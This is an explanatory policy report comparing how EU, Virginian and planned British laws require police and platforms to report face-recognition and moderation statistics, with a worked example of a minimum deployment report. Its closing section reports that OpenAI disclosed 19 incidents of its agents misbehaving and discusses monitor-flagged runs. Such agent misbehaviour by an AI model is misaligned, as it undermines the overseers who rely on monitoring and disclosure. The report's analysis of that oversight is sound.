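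The Act has separate rules for searches of recorded images. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police must send regulators an annual report on their use of these searches, but the article does not specify which figures to include or require anyone to publish the report. Police may combine several deployments in one report, which could hide a site where the system works badly. They must also document each search in the case file and show that record to regulators on request, so a regulator could check a random sample. However, the Act requires the system's own logs to be kept for at least six months, so half of the logs behind an annual report may be gone by the time a regulator reads it.

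Amendments published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 left these reporting duties unchanged but postponed the duty on recorded images to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make existing systems comply, unless they significantly change a system's design before then. The rules on live recognition have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them have applied only since August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), countries were still choosing their enforcement authorities in May 2026.

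### Four sets of duties compared

A 2022 Virginia law, section 15.2-1723.2 of the Code of Virginia, requires more. Local police chiefs who use face recognition must publish the number of searches each year, the number that returned possible candidates, and the number of leads and closed cases that resulted. They must also publish demographic information about the people whose images officers searched for. The software must have recognised at least 98 percent of faces in a relevant NIST test. The law does not require chiefs to report how many leads pointed to the wrong person.

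The next table shows which figures each law names. "No" means the law does not name the figure, though police or platforms may still publish it.

| | AI Act, live recognition | AI Act, recorded images | Digital Services Act | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases scanned | No | No | No | Searches |
| Alerts | No | No | Posts restricted | Searches that returned candidates |
| Confirmed errors | No | No | Reversals after complaints; indicators of accuracy | No |
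| Misses | No | No | Partly, through recall in the common templates | No |
| Group breakdown | No | No | By official EU language | Yes, for people searched for |
| Thresholds | No | No | No | No |

None of the four laws requires reports to include the threshold, although it affects almost every other figure. Only the Digital Services Act comes close to requiring figures on misses, and platforms' recall figures are hard to compare.

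The EU could improve the reports on live recognition without amending the AI Act. The Act requires the Commission's template to include decisions on approval, so the Commission could add the numbers of faces scanned and false alerts. National legislatures can also write more detailed reporting rules into the laws that permit live recognition.

Changing the Digital Services Act would be harder. Davy points out that its metrics are written into the legislation, while data scientists usually revise a metric several times as they discover its flaws. He suggests using other parts of the Act in the meantime. The largest platforms must publish risk assessments, and regulators could expect these to include precision and recall as evidence that moderation works. Approved researchers can also request internal data.

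### Britain's planned law

The UK government announced a new law on police face recognition on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that an independent watchdog will oversee the technology and could ask a court to stop a force from using it. Police will have to use independently tested software, follow a statutory code of practice, and use face recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

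These powers could fix several of the problems inspectors and regulators found. But independent testing before use does not replace reporting afterwards, because cameras, crowds and settings change. The government seems to accept this in principle, since its plan calls for continuing review of the systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

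The Home Office's announcement does not list the figures that forces would have to publish, and its own evidence consists of outcome counts. According to the announcement, police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them. That count would not include anyone stopped by mistake, and the announcement does not give the number of faces scanned or the number of alerts.

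William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan on 17 November but said that it lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether each technology works, how national standards will emerge and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He also reports that practice differs between the forces he has observed, which is a good reason to make them all report the same figures in the same way.

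Webster's first question is which rules will go into the statute and which into the code of practice. For reporting, it is probably best to split them. Parliament could list the required figures in the statute, so that nobody can drop one that looks bad, as U.S. Customs and Border Protection proposed to do with its missed photo-capture goal. The code could define how to calculate each figure, so the watchdog could correct a poor definition without waiting for a new law.

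Parliament has already begun to ask for evidence. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into whether police technologies are delivering their intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026).

### What counts do well

Counts have advantages over tests and audits. A system's log produces many counts automatically, so a force can publish them every month at almost no cost. The log also covers everyone, while a volunteer test may happen once in several years and covers a few hundred people.

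Counts are also the best evidence of scale. London's cameras scanned about 260,000 faces a month in 2024–25 and about 490,000 a month in 2026. No accuracy test would have shown that increase, which matters to anyone who objects to police scanning people they don't suspect. If the police also report the purpose of each deployment, legislators can see when a technology bought to find violent offenders is also being used to find shoplifters or protesters.

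A sudden change in a count can prompt an investigation even if the count does not show its cause. When events are independent, a count with an average of *m* usually stays within about 2√*m* of that average. A camera that averages 100 alerts a week should stay between 80 and 120 in most weeks. If it raises 160, someone should find out why. Without Meta's count, nobody outside the company would have known to ask why its actions against nudity had doubled in late 2024.

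A simple requirement is also more likely to produce a report at all. The five companies that scanned messages for abuse images did not use the Commission's detailed form, which they said arrived too late. Counts are therefore worth requiring from the first day, and estimates of errors and misses as soon as someone can produce them.

### When a count becomes a target

A count becomes less informative once people are judged by it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Officials can improve the figure without lying if they change the threshold, the definition or the place where they use the system.

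British police chiefs felt this kind of pressure in 2024, when they abandoned the stricter threshold for searches of custody photographs after forces complained of losing leads. Although nobody was falsifying figures, a force judged by its number of leads has a reason to prefer the looser threshold, which produces more leads but also more wrong ones.

The next table gives other ways to improve a published figure without improving the system.

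| Target | How to meet it with the same software | Figure that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alerts | Raise the threshold | Recall at the new threshold |
| Lower error rate per face | Scan the same commuters every day | False alerts as a share of alerts |
| More arrests | Add minor offenders to the watchlist | Arrests by type of offence |
| Higher match rate at a border | Lower the threshold | Share of impostors accepted in tests |
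| Fewer successful appeals | Make it harder to appeal | A random recheck of removals |

In most rows, the figure that reveals the change gets worse as the target figure improves. Legislators can therefore make gaming much harder by requiring both figures. A police force that raises its threshold to reduce false alerts would then have to report that it was also missing more wanted people.

### A minimum report for one deployment

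An adequate report follows cases from people's first exposure to the system through to the final outcome, and includes information that cannot be obtained from the log. The next table covers an invented police force that has run live cameras in a town centre for 30 days.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cases exposed | 400,000 faces scanned |
| Alerts | 240 |
| Checks | Officers established identity after 208 alerts: 200 right, 8 wrong. They dismissed 20 alerts on seeing the photographs and lost 12 people in the crowd. |
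| Outcomes | After right matches: 90 arrests, 110 people not arrested. After wrong matches: 8 people questioned, the longest for 25 minutes, and no arrests. |
| Estimated misses | About 50 (likely range 35 to 70) |
| False alerts per million scans, by group | Black people 50, everyone else 10. Ratio 5 (likely range 1 to 32). |
| Settings and changes | Threshold 0.64 throughout. Watchlist increased from 10,000 to 12,000 names on day 16. |
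| Verification | A university ran the test for misses. An auditor reread 100 alert records, chosen at random, and disagreed with the force about two. |

The entry for checks lists unresolved alerts separately because nobody knows whether the 20 dismissed alerts, or the 12 for people lost in the crowd, were correct matches. The share of false alerts is therefore between 8 / 240 and 40 / 240, or 3.3 to 16.7 percent. If the force counted every unresolved alert as correct, it would report only the lower figure.

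To estimate misses, the university put 200 volunteers on the watchlist and had each walk past the cameras once. The system recognised 160 of them, a recall of 80 percent. At that rate, the force's 200 confirmed matches imply that people on the list passed the cameras about 250 times (200 / 0.80) and the system missed about 50. With only 200 volunteers, true recall could plausibly be from 74 to 85 percent, which gives the range of 35 to 70 misses. The number of misses would be slightly higher if some of the unresolved alerts were correct. Beside the figure, the report should state the assumption that wanted people are as easy to recognise as volunteers.

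For the group rates, observers noted the apparent ethnicity of a random sample of passers-by, without recording who they were, and estimated that a quarter were Black. That makes about 100,000 scans of Black people and 300,000 of everyone else. Five of the eight people wrongly flagged were Black:

(5 / 100,000) / (3 / 300,000) = 5

Black people were wrongly flagged at five times the rate of others, but that figure comes from only eight cases. The data are compatible with anything from equal rates to a 32-fold difference, even before allowing for errors in the observers' estimate. A critic therefore can't present "five times" as an established fact, and the force can't claim that it found no bias. The force should add the results of a larger laboratory test of the same software at the same threshold.

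The settings help readers interpret changes. For example, the watchlist's increase from 10,000 to 12,000 names should raise false alerts by about a fifth. Without that entry, readers might think the software had got worse halfway through the month.

The auditor's two disagreements suggest that the force misclassified about five of the 240 alerts. If all five were false alerts that the force had counted as correct, the number of correct matches would fall only from 200 to 195, but the number of confirmed errors would rise from eight to 13.

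The force could have announced 90 arrests, no wrongful arrests and 99.998 percent accuracy in a press release about the same deployment. Its records support all three figures, but readers would not learn that officers had questioned eight people by mistake or that the cameras had probably missed one wanted person in five.

The same fields would work for border agencies and platforms with a few changes. A border agency should report how many travellers its cameras failed to photograph, and estimate how often it misses impostors by sending testers through with other people's passports. A platform should report how many posts its software screened, have people recheck a random sample of removals, and look for violations the software missed among the posts it left up.

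### Cost, privacy, security and gaming

Cost is a reasonable objection to the volunteer test and the audit, which need extra staff. For the rest of the report, the log already holds the scans, alerts and settings, and officers can record checks and outcomes as they work. Forces that use the same software could share one large volunteer test each year and add smaller local ones where conditions differ. The government recently spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales. If a shared test cost £100,000, it would add less than 1 percent to that sum.

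Privacy is a harder problem, because calculating rates for each group requires data on ethnicity. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow police and other users of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and no other data would do. Users must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The ban on sharing protects the people in the data, but it may limit an outside auditor to checking the method and the totals. The amendments do not require anyone to look for bias. A police force that cannot legally collect data on ethnicity can still use volunteers who agree to state theirs.

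Small numbers can also identify people. If a report says that one Asian woman was wrongly flagged in a village on a particular day, her neighbours may guess who she is. Police forces can publish group rates for the whole year and give the daily records only to the watchdog.

Police may argue that publishing thresholds and misses would help criminals avoid the cameras. This is plausible for specific weaknesses, such as a type of hat that defeats the software, so the police should give that information to the watchdog in confidence. It is much less plausible for overall recall, since a fugitive who learns that the cameras recognise 80 percent of people still doesn't know how to avoid being recognised. London's thresholds up to mid-2024 appear in a public judgment from April 2026, and the force has continued to make arrests with the technology. The AI Act keeps "sensitive operational data" out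 of reports to regulators, so national rules should define that phrase narrowly, or a force could use it to withhold its error rates.

Forces could also game the minimum report by running the volunteer test on a bright, quiet morning, or by recruiting tall volunteers who look straight at the camera. The university should therefore choose the time and the volunteers, and the auditor should choose which records to reread.

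When a force or company changes how it calculates a figure, it should publish the old and new versions side by side for at least one period. If TikTok had done this when it changed its method, readers could have seen how much of the fall in its error rate came from the new method and how much from better moderation. Legislators can also reduce the incentive to game the figures by not tying budgets or promotions to any single one.

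### Incident counts from AI developers

AI developers have begun to publish their own counts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had misbehaved. Most of the cases dated from May or June. Readers would need the number of agent runs in the same period to turn this total into a rate, and even that rate would cover only the incidents that OpenAI found and disclosed. There could be more cases from May and June because agents misbehaved more often then, because people used them more, or because OpenAI was looking harder. A company could help to separate these explanations by reporting how many runs its monitors flagged, how many of those its staff reviewed, and what they found in a random sample of unflagged runs.

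Detailed incident descriptions are valuable even without a rate, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure can happen. But incident totals are a poor basis for ranking developers, because a company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds may report 19 incidents, while a company that barely monitors its agents may report none.
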